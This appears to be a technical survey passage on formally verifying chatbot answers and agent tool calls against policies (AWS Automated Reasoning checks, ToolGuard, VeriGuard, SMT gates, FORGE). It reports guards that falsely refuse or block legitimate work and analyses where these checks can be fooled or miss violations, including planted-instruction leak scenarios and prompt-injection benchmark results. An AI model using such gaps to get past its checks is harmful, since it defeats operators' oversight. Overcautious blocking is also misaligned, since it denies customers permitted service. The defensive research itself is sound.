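When merging variables that mean the same thing, the software may miss a pair such as `tenureMonths` and `monthsOfService`, so a rule about one has no effect on the other. It may also merge variables with different meanings, such as hours since booking and hours until departure, so a 24-hour limit on one also applies to the other. The formulas are well formed in both cases.

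The rules can use whole and real numbers, yes-or-no values, lists of named values, arithmetic and the usual logical connectives. They cannot use quantifiers, which express "for every" and "there is some". An and colleagues leave these out because policies written for people seldom need complex quantification. A rule about every passenger on a booking would have to rely on a single variable such as `allPassengersAgreed`, and the logic would not check whether its value was correct.

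Long documents produce a lot to review. From 274 pages, the policy model creator extracted 600 types, 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules.

AWS also suggests having a frontier model rewrite narrative or legal prose as clear logical rules before uploading it. This may improve the extraction, but it adds another step that can change the meaning. Comparing the extracted rules with the uploaded document then only checks them against the rewrite, not the original policy.

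### Reviewing the policy model

ARc offers several ways to find mistakes in the policy model before anyone relies on it. An automatic check looks for unused variables, contradictory rules and groups of rules that share no variables. A fidelity report links each rule to the statements in the document that support it, and scores how much of the document the rules cover and how accurately they represent it.

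Reviewers who do not read SMT-LIB can read the rules in structured English, which the software produces by filling in templates such as "if … then …". This avoids the risk that a language model translating the rules back into English would invent details or hide flaws. The English still contains the variable names, and a reviewer can easily assume that a variable means what its name suggests.

The solver can also generate tests by searching for situations that the rules allow. For the cancellation rule in the first section, it might present an economy booking that is 30 hours old and eligible for cancellation. The walkthrough in AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) has a person mark each scenario as possible or impossible. If the person marked this one impossible, that would show that the rule had been misread.

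These tests involve no translation at run time, so a mismatch points to an error in the policy model. People can also write tests as questions and answers. Those tests cover the whole system, so a failure may come from the rules or from the translation of the answer.

### Comparing several translations of an answer

The answer verifier uses language models to translate each answer into premises and conclusions. Premises are the facts and conditions in the question or answer, and a conclusion is what the answer claims follows from them. "Since you have at least $50, you can enter the park" has the premise `(>= totalAdmissionFund 50)` and the conclusion `isEntryAllowed`. A longer answer may contain several pairs.

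This is a harder form of state extraction than reading the labelled arguments of a tool call. ARc therefore has three models translate the same text, and uses the solver to measure how far they agree. For a premise P and a conclusion C, the confidence score is

confidence(P, C) = (number of translations T with T ⊨ (P ⇒ C) and T ⊭ ¬P) / (number of translations)

The symbol ⊨ means "logically implies", and ⊭ means "does not imply". A translation supports the pair if it implies "if P, then C" and leaves P possible. The second condition is needed because a translation that rules out P would imply "if P, then C" for any C. By default, all three translations must support a pair before ARc relies on it.

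ARc compares the translations by meaning, so "at most 24 hours" and "not more than 24 hours" count as agreement. *LINC* (2023), an earlier system that combines a language model with a logic prover, also uses several translations, but they all come from one model, and it takes a majority vote on the prover's verdicts. Two translations that misread a question in different ways can still produce the same verdict, which LINC would count as agreement, while ARc would detect that the translations differ.

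The formula tests implication in only one direction. Suppose one model translates the answer as "anyone with $30 can enter" and the others translate it as "anyone with $50 can enter". The $30 translation implies the $50 one, so the $50 pair has full support. This does little harm, because ARc scores every pair from every translation. The $30 pair scores only 1/3, and ARc reports the disagreement.

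The three models may still agree on a wrong translation, particularly if a variable's description is misleading. ARc uses this redundancy only for answers. It translates each span of the policy once and relies on testing and review to catch mistakes in that translation.

### The seven findings

ARc then compares each pair with the policy model, M, and returns one of seven findings. It tests for them in this order:

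| Finding | Condition |
|---|---|
| TooComplex | The text or its translation exceeds the size limit |
| TranslationAmbiguous | Confidence is below the threshold |
| NoTranslations | The models cannot express the text in the policy's variables |
| Impossible | M ⊨ ¬P: the premises contradict the policy model |
| Invalid | M ∧ P ⊨ ¬C: the conclusion must be false |
| Valid | M ∧ P ⊨ C: the conclusion must be true |
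| Satisfiable | Neither C nor ¬C follows: the conclusion may be true or false |

As with the cancellation rule, the solver proves that a conclusion is Valid by showing that its negation is `unsat`. The order of the tests matters because anything follows from a contradiction. If the premises contradicted the policy model and ARc skipped the test for Impossible, the solver could prove both the conclusion and its opposite.

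Only a Valid finding counts as approval. If an answer produces several findings, the overall result is the worst of them, and AWS ranks an ambiguous translation as worse than an Invalid finding.

A Valid finding applies only to the parts of the text that the models translated. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who claims an extension with a fake doctor's note. If the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine, ARc may find the claim Valid. ARc can list the untranslated words alongside the finding, but the application has to look at them.

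The premises also come from the conversation, not from company records. If a customer falsely says that the airline denied her boarding, ARc can correctly return a Valid finding because a refund follows from what she said. The airline still has to check her claim before paying the refund.

### The park example

An and colleagues illustrate the checks with a park's admission policy. Regular admission costs $50, and the low-season price is 75% of that. Seniors get a 40% discount, and any discount carries a $10 processing fee. Visitors can pay up to half of the final admission with credits, which are worth $1 each and sold in lots of five for $3. Using credits caps the discount at 25%. A 10% tax applies to the final expense.

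A senior with $35.40 asks whether she can visit in low season, and the chatbot replies that $35.40 is not enough. Without credits, the chatbot is right:

- low-season price: $50 × 0.75 = $37.50
- after the 40% discount: $37.50 × 0.60 = $22.50
- with the processing fee: $22.50 + $10 = $32.50
- with tax: $32.50 × 1.10 = $35.75

She is 35 cents short. Credits look like a bad deal because they reduce her discount, but each one costs only 60 cents. With 15 credits, she can afford the visit:

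- after the 25% discount: $37.50 × 0.75 = $28.125
- with the processing fee: $28.125 + $10 = $38.125
- cash still due after $15 in credits: $38.125 − $15 = $23.125
- cash plus the $9 cost of the credits: $23.125 + $9 = $32.125
- with tax: $32.125 × 1.10 = $35.3375

ARc returns Satisfiable and gives two cases, one with three lots of credits where she gets in and one with none where she does not. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, both from 2025, judged the chatbot's answer valid, dismissing credits because of the lower discount without calculating the price.

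Invalid would arguably be a better verdict than Satisfiable. The visitor can choose to buy credits, so "not enough" is wrong. In the policy model, the number of credits is an unknown fact about the case, and the natural way to say that *some* number would be enough needs a quantifier. This makes little practical difference here, since ARc withholds approval either way.

The verdict also depends on how the policy model defines "final expense". In the calculation above, tax applies to what the visitor spends. If it applied to the full $38.125 admission fee, the total with 15 credits would be $23.125 + $9 + $3.8125 = $35.9375. She could not buy more credits, because 20 would exceed half the fee. The chatbot's answer would then be Valid.

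### What 99% soundness measures

An and colleagues tested ARc on ConditionalQA-logic, a dataset they built from a benchmark of questions whose answers hold only under stated conditions. The dataset has 377 valid answers and 186 that are not valid. They made most of the answers that are not valid by removing conditions from correct answers, reversing the answers or combining contradictory ones. They ran ARc on each of the 563 items three times, for 1,689 decisions, using policy models that no person had reviewed.

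With its default settings, ARc approved 169 answers correctly and 10 wrongly. The table compares these results with those from other settings, LINC and language models acting as judges. The judge panel required all three votes to agree.

| System | Correct approvals | Wrong approvals | Soundness | Recall | Share of approvals that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARc, all three translations agree | 169 | 10 | 99.4% | 14.9% | 5.6% |
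| ARc, two of three agree | 191 | 14 | 99.2% | 16.9% | 6.8% |
| ARc, one translation | 317 | 27 | 98.4% | 28.0% | 7.8% |
| Panel of model judges | 366 | 30 | 98.2% | 32.4% | 7.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, with extended thinking | 622 | 49 | 97.1% | 55.0% | 7.3% |
| LINC | 75 | 1 | 99.9% | 6.6% | 1.3% |

Recall is the share of valid answers that a system approves, so ARc did not approve about 85% of the valid answers. LINC wrongly approved only one answer, but it could not formalise the text in 696 of the 1,689 decisions, compared with 5 for ARc.

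Soundness here is the share of all decisions that are not wrong approvals: 1 − 10/1,689 = 99.4%. A system that approves nothing would score 100%. Someone looking at an approved answer needs to know the share of approvals that are wrong, which was 10 of 179, or 5.6%.

An and colleagues chose their measure because ARc's customers run chatbots that handle thousands of conversations a day and want to know how likely a request is to end in a wrong approval. They acknowledge that the measure rewards withholding approval, so they also report recall. They don't consider an unapproved answer a failure, because a model can revise it or a person can take over.

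This is a reasonable way for an operator to plan for harm. But An and colleagues also argue that 99.4% soundness makes Valid findings reliable enough to reduce the need for review. Whether to reduce review depends on how often approved answers are wrong, which soundness does not measure.

Their target of at least 99% soundness, with recall as a tie-breaker, also fails to distinguish a careful system from one that withholds approvals at random. Randomly discarding two thirds of the Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge's approvals would leave about 207 correct and 16 wrong ones, giving 99.0% soundness and 18% recall. That recall is higher than in either ARc setting that meets the target, although the judge would be no better at telling right from wrong. The share of approvals that are wrong is still lower for ARc than for the judges, but only modestly.

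Each figure also depends on the share of answers that were bad. Approving everything would score 67% on the benchmark, where a third of the answers are not valid, and 95% on a chatbot whose answers are wrong 5% of the time. If ARc's error rates carried over to that chatbot, about 0.6% of the answers ARc approved would be wrong. However, An and colleagues caution that their mechanically altered answers may not resemble the mistakes language models make in practice.

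AWS uses yet another measure to advertise the product. Its *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". AWS's later *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock* defines this figure as the rate of correct findings *given an unambiguous translation*. It therefore excludes cases where translation, the step most likely to fail, produced no clear result. Most readers would take the figure to mean that ARc recognises nearly all correct responses, but on ConditionalQA-logic ARc recognised 14.9% of them.

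ARc's advantage over model judges may shrink as models improve. In the 2025 version of the benchmark, 12.6% of the approvals by a single Claude Sonnet 3.7 judge were wrong. In the later version, the figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended thinking was 8.0%. ARc's figure fell less, from 7.4% to 5.6%. Much stronger models are now available, and they could improve both the judges and ARc's translations.

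### A general rule and its exception

To study the effect of human review, An and colleagues made two policy models of Ryanair's refund policy, one straight from the policy model creator and one that people had revised. The document begins with a broad rule that passengers get no refund if their flight operated and they did not travel. Further on, it lists special circumstances in which they do, including denied boarding. The policy model creator turned these into two separate rules:

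```
(=> (and didFlightOperate (not didPassengerTravel))
    (not isRefundEligible))
(=> (= flightDisruptionReason DENIED_BOARDING)
    isRefundEligible)
```

A human reader understands that the later rule overrides the earlier one, but the solver applies both equally. When a passenger said her flight had left without her because she was denied boarding, the chatbot correctly told her she could have a refund. ARc returned Impossible because her premises made her both eligible and ineligible. This is a false refusal, but it is useful to whoever maintains the policy model because the finding lists both rules.

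The same two rules can also produce a false approval without warning. Suppose another passenger says only that his flight operated and he did not travel, and the chatbot tells him he cannot have a refund. This answer follows from the general rule, so ARc returns Valid. In his case, the two rules together even imply that the airline did not deny him boarding, because they would conflict if it had. The correct finding is Satisfiable, because an exception may apply.

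The repair is to write the exception into the general rule:

```
(=> (and didFlightOperate (not didPassengerTravel)
         (not (= flightDisruptionReason DENIED_BOARDING)))
    (not isRefundEligible))
```

Every other exception in the document needs the same treatment. Catala, a programming language for legislation, has built-in support for general rules with exceptions, but in SMT-LIB someone has to write them out explicitly.

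Such a repair can easily remove part of a policy. AWS's *Troubleshoot and refine your Automated Reasoning policy* gives the example of one rule that makes full-time employees eligible for leave and another that makes anyone with six months' service or less ineligible. It recommends merging them into a rule that makes full-time employees with more than six months' service eligible. This resolves the conflict but also removes the prohibition, because the merged rule doesn't deny leave to anyone. If a chatbot told a part-time employee with three months' service that she was eligible, ARc would return Invalid before the merge and Satisfiable after it.

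Human review of the Ryanair policy took several person-hours. An and colleagues then ran 62 tests, made up of statements copied from the policy, questions and answers written by a language model, and others written by three people. Of the 44 valid answers, ARc approved 11 with the original policy model and 20 with the revised one, so recall rose from 25% to 45.5%. Wrong approvals fell from two to none, which raised soundness from 96.8% to 100%.

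The improvement in recall is substantial, but the 100% is based on only 18 answers that ARc should not have approved. ARc approved none of them, but its true rate of wrong approvals for such answers could still be as high as 15% at the 95% confidence level. The reviewers had also used some of the 62 tests while revising the policy model, and only about a third were new.

Reviewers spent some of their time on questions that no translation could settle. Under the policy, passengers may get a refund for a delay of at least five hours, but it is unclear whether those who took the delayed flight can still claim it. The policy also does not specify what happens if a death occurs on the day of travel rather than before it.

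### Revising answers

ARc returns findings but does not block anything, so the application decides whether to send an answer, revise it or pass the conversation to a person. For agents that take actions, AWS applies automated reasoning at a separate layer, where its policy language Cedar controls permissions. In December 2026 it also introduced AWS Greenlight. According to *AWS executives* (Faye, 2026), this service generates policies from an agent's business rules and tools and proves that they hold on every code path.

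The findings are detailed enough for a language model to use as feedback. For the park visitor, the two cases show that the answer depends on credits, so a model could revise it to say that $35.40 is enough if she buys 15 credits. ARc would also approve the less helpful answer that $35.40 is not enough without credits.

An and colleagues tried this with human-reviewed policies from six businesses. Three rounds of revision raised the share of Valid answers from 9% to 46%. Within five rounds, 69% of the answers that began as Satisfiable became Valid, compared with 25% of those with ambiguous translations and none of those that began as Impossible. When a translation was ambiguous or failed, the cause was often a missing variable or two overlapping variables in the policy model, which changing the answer could not fix.

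These percentages use ARc's own verdicts, so they do not show how many revised answers were correct. ConditionalQA-logic allows a partial check, because human annotators had marked 14 of its questions as unanswerable from the document. After up to ten rounds of revision, ARc had approved an answer to one of them. Four methods based on model judges, each revising answers with its own feedback, approved answers to between 9 and 14. ARc was also less likely to approve answers in general. Its share of Valid answers on this benchmark rose only from 10.5% to 23.6%, perhaps partly because nobody had reviewed the policy models.

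Each check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average because it calls three models, and every round of revision adds another check. The service supports only English and needs a complete response, so an application cannot check text as it appears. Exponents and irrational numbers may cause the service to time out. An and colleagues add that tables, cross-references, unstated assumptions and ambiguous pronouns are hard to formalise without human help.

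### Refining the rules against tests

Until recently, people had to trace a failed test to a rule and correct the rule themselves. In June 2026, AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* announced two ways to automate this. One handles ambiguous translations by rewriting variable descriptions and merging variables that overlap. For example, it would merge `monthsOfService` into `tenureMonths` and add an instruction to convert years to months.

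The other workflow changes the rules. It takes the policy model, the source document, a set of tests and optional instructions, then tries changes until the failing tests pass. A person sees the proposed changes and their effect on each test, and must approve the changes before they take effect. AWS warns that either workflow may fail to fix a test or may break others.

Passing the tests also doesn't guarantee that the rules are correct. AWS demonstrates the workflow with a parental-leave policy that wrongly approves leave for a part-time employee with eight months' service. The workflow deletes the rule that grants leave after six months and adds one that makes part-time employees ineligible. All four tests then pass. But unless some other rule grants leave to full-time employees, ARc can no longer confirm a correct answer that a full-time employee is eligible, and none of the four tests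 reveals this.

AWS advises customers to give the test results more weight than the list of changed rules when deciding whether to accept a proposal. In this example, however, a reviewer would see the problem in the list, which shows the deleted rule. AWS also recommends comparing fidelity reports from before and after, because refinement can make a rule less faithful to the source document in order to pass a test. A drop in the coverage score might reveal the missing rule. A test in which a full-time employee with eight months' service should be eligible would catch the deletion directly, but someone would have to think to write it.

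## ToolGuard and VeriGuard, generated Python guards with tests or proofs

ToolGuard, from IBM Research, and VeriGuard both turn a written policy into Python functions that can block an agent's tool calls. AWS's refinement workflow changes rules until they pass customer-supplied tests, whereas ToolGuard uses a language model to write both the tests and the code. VeriGuard also requires a proof that the code meets a contract, a formal statement of what a function may assume about its inputs and what it must return.

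### How ToolGuard writes a guard

*Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into two steps. First, a language model reads the policy document and descriptions of the agent's tools, then lists the rules that apply to each tool. For the airline, the 24-hour limit, the insurance condition and the need for explicit customer confirmation all belong to `cancel_reservation`. The model records which sentences each rule came from, then searches the document again for rules it missed. It sets aside any rule that a program could not check with the available information.

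The model also writes examples of requests that comply with each rule and requests that violate it. In one compliant example, a customer cancels an insured basic economy booking for a reason the insurance covers. According to PyPI's *Policy adherence code generation for guarding AI agent tools*, the developers keep the two steps separate so that a person can review this output and, for instance, remove a wrong example.

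In the second step, ordinary software produces more than 800 lines of supporting code, including the data types and an empty guard for each tool. A model then turns the examples into tests and fills in the guards. For the rule that a flight must have enough free seats, a test might request three economy seats and supply a fake reply from the lookup tool showing only two left. The software runs a type checker and the tests, and the model revises each guard until the guard passes or the model runs out of attempts.

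A finished guard can read the tool call's arguments and the conversation, and it can call read-only tools. These tools make state extraction more reliable. For example, a cancellation guard can look up the purchase time in the reservation record instead of relying on what the customer said.

Each rule becomes a separate function, and the tool runs only if every function approves. This works for rules that add requirements but is risky for rules that list alternatives. The airline allows cancellation within 24 hours *or* if it cancelled the flight, and the first step splits rules, especially where "or" joins the conditions. If each condition became a function that blocked the call when that condition was not met, a customer would have to meet both. The generated tests could miss this mistake because each one covers only one rule.

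### Hand-written tests and airline tasks

The guards and their generated tests come from the same reading of the policy, so Zwerdling and colleagues also wrote 61 tests by hand for the six airline tools that change records. Guards written by GPT-4.1 passed 82% of these tests on average when people had matched the rules to the tools, and 75% when a model had. Claude Sonnet 3.5's guards passed 80% with the human mapping, but GPT-4o's passed 31%.

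Even the best fully generated guards failed a quarter of the independent tests. Tests of compliant cases failed more often than tests of violations. The researchers traced this to made-up code that stopped a guard from finishing. In practice, this would probably cause false refusals.

The first step also misses some policy passages. GPT-4o found 77% of the passages that people had linked to tools, and it did worse when the researchers appended irrelevant policies to the document. ToolGuard generates neither a guard nor a test for a missed passage, so the remaining tests can all pass despite the omission.

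For their main experiment, Zwerdling and colleagues used τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. They chose the 22 of its 50 airline tasks in which the customer asks for something the policy forbids, and ran each ten times. Average success rose from 45.0% without guards to 68.5% with fully generated ones, and the number of tasks that succeeded in all ten attempts rose from 5 to 11. Showing the agent the policy again before each action raised that number only to 6.

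However, all 22 tasks involve a forbidden request, so a guard that blocks too much could still do well on them. *PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) tested ToolGuard on all 50 airline tasks of τ²-bench. ToolGuard raised GPT 5.4's pass^4 from 46% to 52% but cut Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 72% to 58% by blocking legitimate changes. The guards in this test received no conversation history, although the original design includes it, so the results may understate what ToolGuard can do.

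Developers can add ToolGuard to agents they build in Langflow, a workflow tool. Langflow's *Policies (Beta)* describes one mode that generates new guards and another that reuses existing ones. Once the guards have been reviewed, reusing them is safer, since regenerating them may produce code that nobody has read.

### How VeriGuard adds a proof

VeriGuard starts from a request in ordinary language, such as a ban on sending emails to addresses outside the company, and a description of the agent. It then works through five steps:

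1. A model writes a Python policy function and lists the values it needs, such as an email's recipients.
2. The model restates the request as if-then conditions that cover what the function should allow and what it should deny.
3. The model looks for ambiguities and counterexamples, decides how to resolve each ambiguity, and writes a final list of requirements.
4. The model writes tests for the function and uses any error messages to repair it.
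5. The model translates the conditions into a contract, and Nagini, a program that proves properties of Python code without running it, checks the function against the contract. If the proof fails, the model uses the counterexample to try again.

Step 3 can change what the policy means. If the model decides that a contractor's address counts as a company address, every later step will enforce that decision. The VeriGuard paper accepts that the proof is useful only if the user confirms that the generated conditions match what they intended.

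For the email request, a simplified contract could look like this:

```python
from nagini_contracts.contracts import *

def policy(outside: int) -> bool:
    Requires(outside >= 0)
    Ensures(Result() == (outside == 0))
    return outside < 1
```

Here `outside` is the number of recipients outside the company. `Requires` states the precondition, which the function may assume, and `Ensures` states the postcondition, which it must guarantee. The postcondition is that the function returns true exactly when there are no outside recipients. Nagini has to prove this for every whole number from zero up.

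The function tests whether the number is less than one, which is the same as testing for zero only because a count cannot be negative. Without that precondition, the proof would fail, with −1 as a counterexample. If the model had written `outside <= 1`, the counterexample would be 1, where the function approves an email to one outside address.

Bhat and colleagues generate Lean proofs of the same kind of claim for single verifiers, but VeriGuard's proofs require trust in more software. Nagini translates the Python code for Viper, a verification framework that relies on z3, so a bug in any of the three could cause an incorrect function to pass verification.

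At run time, another language model reads the agent's instructions, output and available context and fills in the function's arguments. The proof doesn't cover mistakes in this step. VeriGuard's example is an email to two people, one whose address appears in the request and one whose address the agent has to look up. If the model left out the second person, the function would correctly approve an incomplete list of recipients. An attacker who can plant text in the agent's context may also be able to mislead the model.

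### What VeriGuard's experiments show

VeriGuard's developers tested it on Agent Security Bench, which attacks agents through the user's prompt, tool results, their memory, and hidden triggers in their planning examples. The table averages the results over these four attack types.

| Agent model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, VeriGuard | Task success, no attack | Task success under attack, VeriGuard |
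|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.9% | 0.0% | 61.7% | 63.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.1% | 0.0% | 76.5% | 67.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.7% | 0.0% | 70.1% | 57.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.9% | 0.0% | 99.8% | 85.1% |

VeriGuard and a simpler baseline called GuardRail both stopped every attack on all four models, but agents finished more of their legitimate work with VeriGuard. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, task success under attack was 67.3% with VeriGuard and 51.5% with GuardRail, and on Claude Sonnet 4 it was 85.1% with VeriGuard and 68.3% with GuardRail. Rephrasing the user's prompt was a much weaker defence, and 71.8% of attacks through the prompt still succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash.

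In an ablation on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the developers added VeriGuard's steps one at a time. Generating a policy function reduced average attack success from 53.5% to about 10%. Further checks reduced it to zero before the formal verification step, so the benchmark could not measure any protection the proof might add on inputs outside it.

Task success depended heavily on how the software acted on a verdict. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, ending the task after a violation stopped every attack but reduced task success to zero. Blocking only the suspicious tool call gave 44.6% task success, about level with GuardRail. Warning the agent and letting it replan gave 62.1%, but 11.9% of attacks succeeded. VeriGuard combines blocking with replanning, which gave 63.3% and stopped every attack. Most of its lead over GuardRail on this model therefore seems to come from replanning, which does not depend on a proof.

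With GPT-4o, VeriGuard also correctly classified every case in EICU-AC, an access-control benchmark for hospital data, and 95.1% of cases in Mind2Web-SC, an access-control benchmark for web tasks. AGrail, a system that adapts its safety checks as it runs, scored higher on Mind2Web-SC, at 98.4%. GuardAgent, which uses a language model to generate checking code for each request, scored 90.0%, and hand-coded rules scored 77.5%. The figures for these other systems come from earlier papers.

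VeriGuard caught 99% of the violations on Mind2Web-SC, but 8.7% of its blocks were false refusals. If Nagini proved the functions correct, these errors must have come from outside the proof, such as from the contracts or the extracted arguments.

These results don't show whether tests or proofs work better, because ToolGuard and VeriGuard have no benchmark in common. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) note in *NOMOS* that VeriGuard's developers released no code. IBM released ToolGuard's library but not the 61 hand-written tests or the software that ran the agent, so outsiders cannot fully reproduce either set of results.

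### What tests and contracts can miss

Yu and colleagues point out that generated tests give evidence only about the cases they contain. ToolGuard's documentation includes a toy calculator policy that forbids adding two numbers whose product is 365, with 5 and 73 as the example. A guard that blocked only that pair would pass a test based on the example but would let someone add 1 and 365. Similarly, tests of the cancellation rule at 10 and 30 hours would miss a limit wrongly set to 25 hours. A correct contract would expose both mistakes.

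A model can also write a contract that is too weak. If the email contract had the precondition `Requires(outside == 0)`, a function that always returned true would satisfy the contract, because the proof would consider only emails that the policy allows. One test with an outside recipient would expose the problem. VeriGuard's tests are therefore a useful addition to its proofs, and ToolGuard could benefit from adding contracts.

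Neither method catches a misreading of the policy that the model repeats in everything it writes. If the model took "within 24 hours of purchase" to mean 24 hours before departure, ToolGuard's examples, tests and guard could all be consistent with one another, and so could VeriGuard's conditions, contract and function.

Human reviewers can catch such a misreading more easily in examples than in contracts. An airline employee would quickly question an example that allows an economy customer to cancel a month-old booking 20 hours before departure, but could easily overlook the same error in a contract that refers only to `hours`. Contracts are better for finding omissions because they state the whole rule, while a list of examples doesn't show which cases are missing.

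Another approach is to generate two formal accounts and look for disagreements. *MANTRA* (2026), a system that builds compliance benchmarks, generates a set of checks and a model of how the tools and their environment behave. z3 then searches for a sequence of tool calls, up to a fixed length, that satisfies one but not the other. For example, the environment model might allow an agent to assign a warehouse picker before checking the inventory, while the checks require the opposite order. A person can then investigate which account is wrong. A mistake that appears in both accounts produces no conflict, so the comparison helps most when different models or people write the two accounts.

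Contracts can also cover more than one action. In *Soteria* (2026), the agent writes a plan before acting, and Dafny, an automated program verifier, checks it. Dafny must prove that the plan cannot get stuck, that every possible run obeys the policy, and that each tool call meets its precondition. The last condition has this form:

Σ(s) ∧ g ⇒ P(v)

Here Σ(s) is what the plan guarantees at its current point, g is the condition for taking the next branch, and P(v) is the tool's precondition for its arguments. If a plan calls the cancellation tool only in a branch where `hours <= 24`, that condition implies the short cancellation rule. Checking the plan catches errors before the agent acts, whereas a guard may block the third step after the first two have already changed records. It suits planned workflows better than open-ended conversations.

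### Running a solver at every tool call

In *Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents*, Winston, Winston and Just (2026) keep the rules as SMT formulas and run z3 whenever the agent proposes a tool call. They needed four attempts to produce a usable translation of the 1,242-word airline policy in τ²-bench.

When asked directly for the formulas, a language model produced syntax errors and undefined symbols. Feeding z3's error messages back to the model fixed the syntax, but the resulting 50 to 60 lines left out many essential rules. AWS's Automated Reasoning tool produced about 600 lines, which a language model judged to cover around 95% of the policy. Many of the generated rules were still too weak, so the researchers added their own prompting instructions and corrected the formulas by hand.

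The cancellation rule shows what was wrong. In simplified form, AWS's tool produced the first of these formulas, while the short version of the rule needs the second:

```
(=> (<= hours 24) may-cancel)
(= may-cancel (or (<= hours 24) business))
```

The first formula allows cancellation within 24 hours but doesn't restrict later cancellations. For an economy booking that is 30 hours old, z3 can therefore set `may-cancel` to true and return `sat`. This gate treats `sat` as permission, so it allows the forbidden cancellation. The second formula forces `may-cancel` to be false, so z3 returns `unsat` and the gate blocks the call.

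The same weak formula would do less harm in Amazon's own service, which requires proof of compliance instead of only looking for a contradiction. If a chatbot told this customer that she could cancel, ARc would return Satisfiable and withhold approval.

Even the corrected formula lets a call through if the purchase time is missing, because z3 can assign a value of 24 hours or less. The gate could hold such calls if it also ran the second z3 query from the first section, which tests the negated rule.

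GPT-4o extracts the values from the conversation and the tool call, so this gate has the same weakness as VeriGuard. When z3 returns `unsat`, the agent receives a minimal set of conflicting statements and can revise its plan up to three times. Like ToolGuard, the gate acts only after the agent proposes a call, as Kang and colleagues observe in *POLICYGUIDE*, so it cannot help a customer whose agent wrongly refuses to make one.

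Winston and colleagues ran all 50 airline tasks four times with GPT-4.1 as the agent. The gate reduced the share of record-changing calls that were invalid from about half to 29%, but the agent also made somewhat fewer correct calls. Overall task success improved only slightly, but results became more consistent. The success rate fell by 26% between pass^1 and pass^4 with the gate, compared with 40% without it.

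These results probably overstate how well the method works, because the researchers had used runs of the same benchmark to find and repair weak rules. The remaining 29% is high for a gate that checks every call, though the policy may have permitted some of those calls even if they were wrong for the task.

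## FORGE and Cedar, translation into restricted policy languages

Winston and colleagues used benchmark runs to find their weak airline rules. Finding every situation in which a policy allows a cancellation in advance would be better, but no general procedure can do this for rules written in Python, because Python can express any computation, including one that never finishes. Some teams therefore have the language model translate the policy into a much smaller language, where every policy produces a verdict. A program can then check whether two rules conflict, whether one makes another redundant, or whether a rule can ever apply.

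Datalog, a rule language from database research, suits policies about how one event led to another, while Cedar, AWS's permission language, suits policies about who may do what to which record.

### Rules about what influenced an action

FORGE, first circulated as PCAS, enforces Datalog policies on agents while they run. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) argue that many policies depend on what led up to a tool call. For example, emailing an outside address is harmless if the text comes from a public brochure, but emailing the same address with the same tool is a leak if a planted instruction in a vendor's document has just led the agent to read a confidential file.

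FORGE therefore keeps a graph of the run. Each message, tool call and tool result is a node, and edges link it to the earlier events that may have influenced it. When the language model writes a response, for example, the software links that response to every message in the history the model received. A Datalog policy can then describe the leak:

```
Tainted(e) :- Untrusted(e).
Tainted(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), Tainted(d).
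Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

The part before `:-` holds if everything after it holds. An event is tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on another tainted event. The second line defines `Tainted` recursively, so the label passes along a chain of any length. `HasSecret` has a similar definition that starts from sensitive files. The last line denies an outside email that depends on both untrusted input and sensitive files.

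A Datalog engine applies the rules until they yield no new facts. It always stops, because it can derive only finitely many facts from a finite run. Rules may use "not", but no definition may depend on its own negation, so there is only one possible result.

Every action has to pass through a reference monitor, which checks it against the policy. The monitor intercepts a tool call, waits until the graph contains everything the call depends on, and evaluates the policy. If the rules yield `Deny`, the call does not run and the agent receives an explanation. If they yield only `Allow`, the call runs. If they yield neither, the operator's default applies. The median check takes less than a millisecond.

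Palumbo and colleagues prove that a call never runs if the policy denies it, provided that the facts given to the monitor are true and no relevant fact is missing. The second condition is demanding because Datalog treats anything it cannot derive as false, so there is no "undecided" verdict. For example, one airline rule denies a booking with checked bags unless the customer asked for them. If the software fails to recognise the request, the monitor wrongly refuses the booking. If the software fails to label a file as sensitive, the monitor wrongly approves a call under the email rule above.

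The graph is also conservative because it treats everything in the model's context as a possible influence. A rule that blocks all consequential actions after the agent has read untrusted text will therefore block many legitimate ones. On AgentDojo, an agent with such a rule completed 33.2% of its ordinary tasks. The agent completed 62.5% with a finer FORGE policy that traces individual arguments, such as an email's destination, back to the user's request or a trusted record. Attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time under either policy. Without a policy, the agent completed 83.7% of tasks and 14.1% of attacks succeeded. All three set-ups also repeated the user's request to the model after each batch of tool results.

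### Translating the cancellation rule

With simplified names, the four grounds on which the τ²-bench airline allows a cancellation look like this in Datalog:

```
MayCancel(r) :- BookedWithin24h(r).
MayCancel(r) :- AirlineCancelled(r).
MayCancel(r) :- BusinessClass(r).
MayCancel(r) :- Insured(r), CoveredReason(r).
Deny(a) :- Cancels(a, r), not MayCancel(r).
```

Separate lines are alternatives, and a comma means "and". This notation helps avoid two mistakes from the previous section. The four grounds stay together as ways to satisfy one condition, whereas ToolGuard risks turning them into four requirements. `MayCancel` is also false unless one of the four lines makes it true, which rules out the late economy cancellation that the one-directional formula from AWS's tool allowed.

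FORGE's translator uses a language model to split the policy into numbered requirements and write rules that cite them. It then runs a coverage check to find requirements that no rule cites, and an entailment check to test whether the cited requirement justifies the rule. For the entailment check, a model describes the rule in English without seeing the requirement, and the translator compares that description with the requirement.

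As a further check, a language model reads the policy and judges each tool call proposed in recorded runs. The translator then revises its rules until they match these judgements or someone decides that a judgement was wrong. The same model serves as judge and translator, so it may misread the policy in the same way in both roles.

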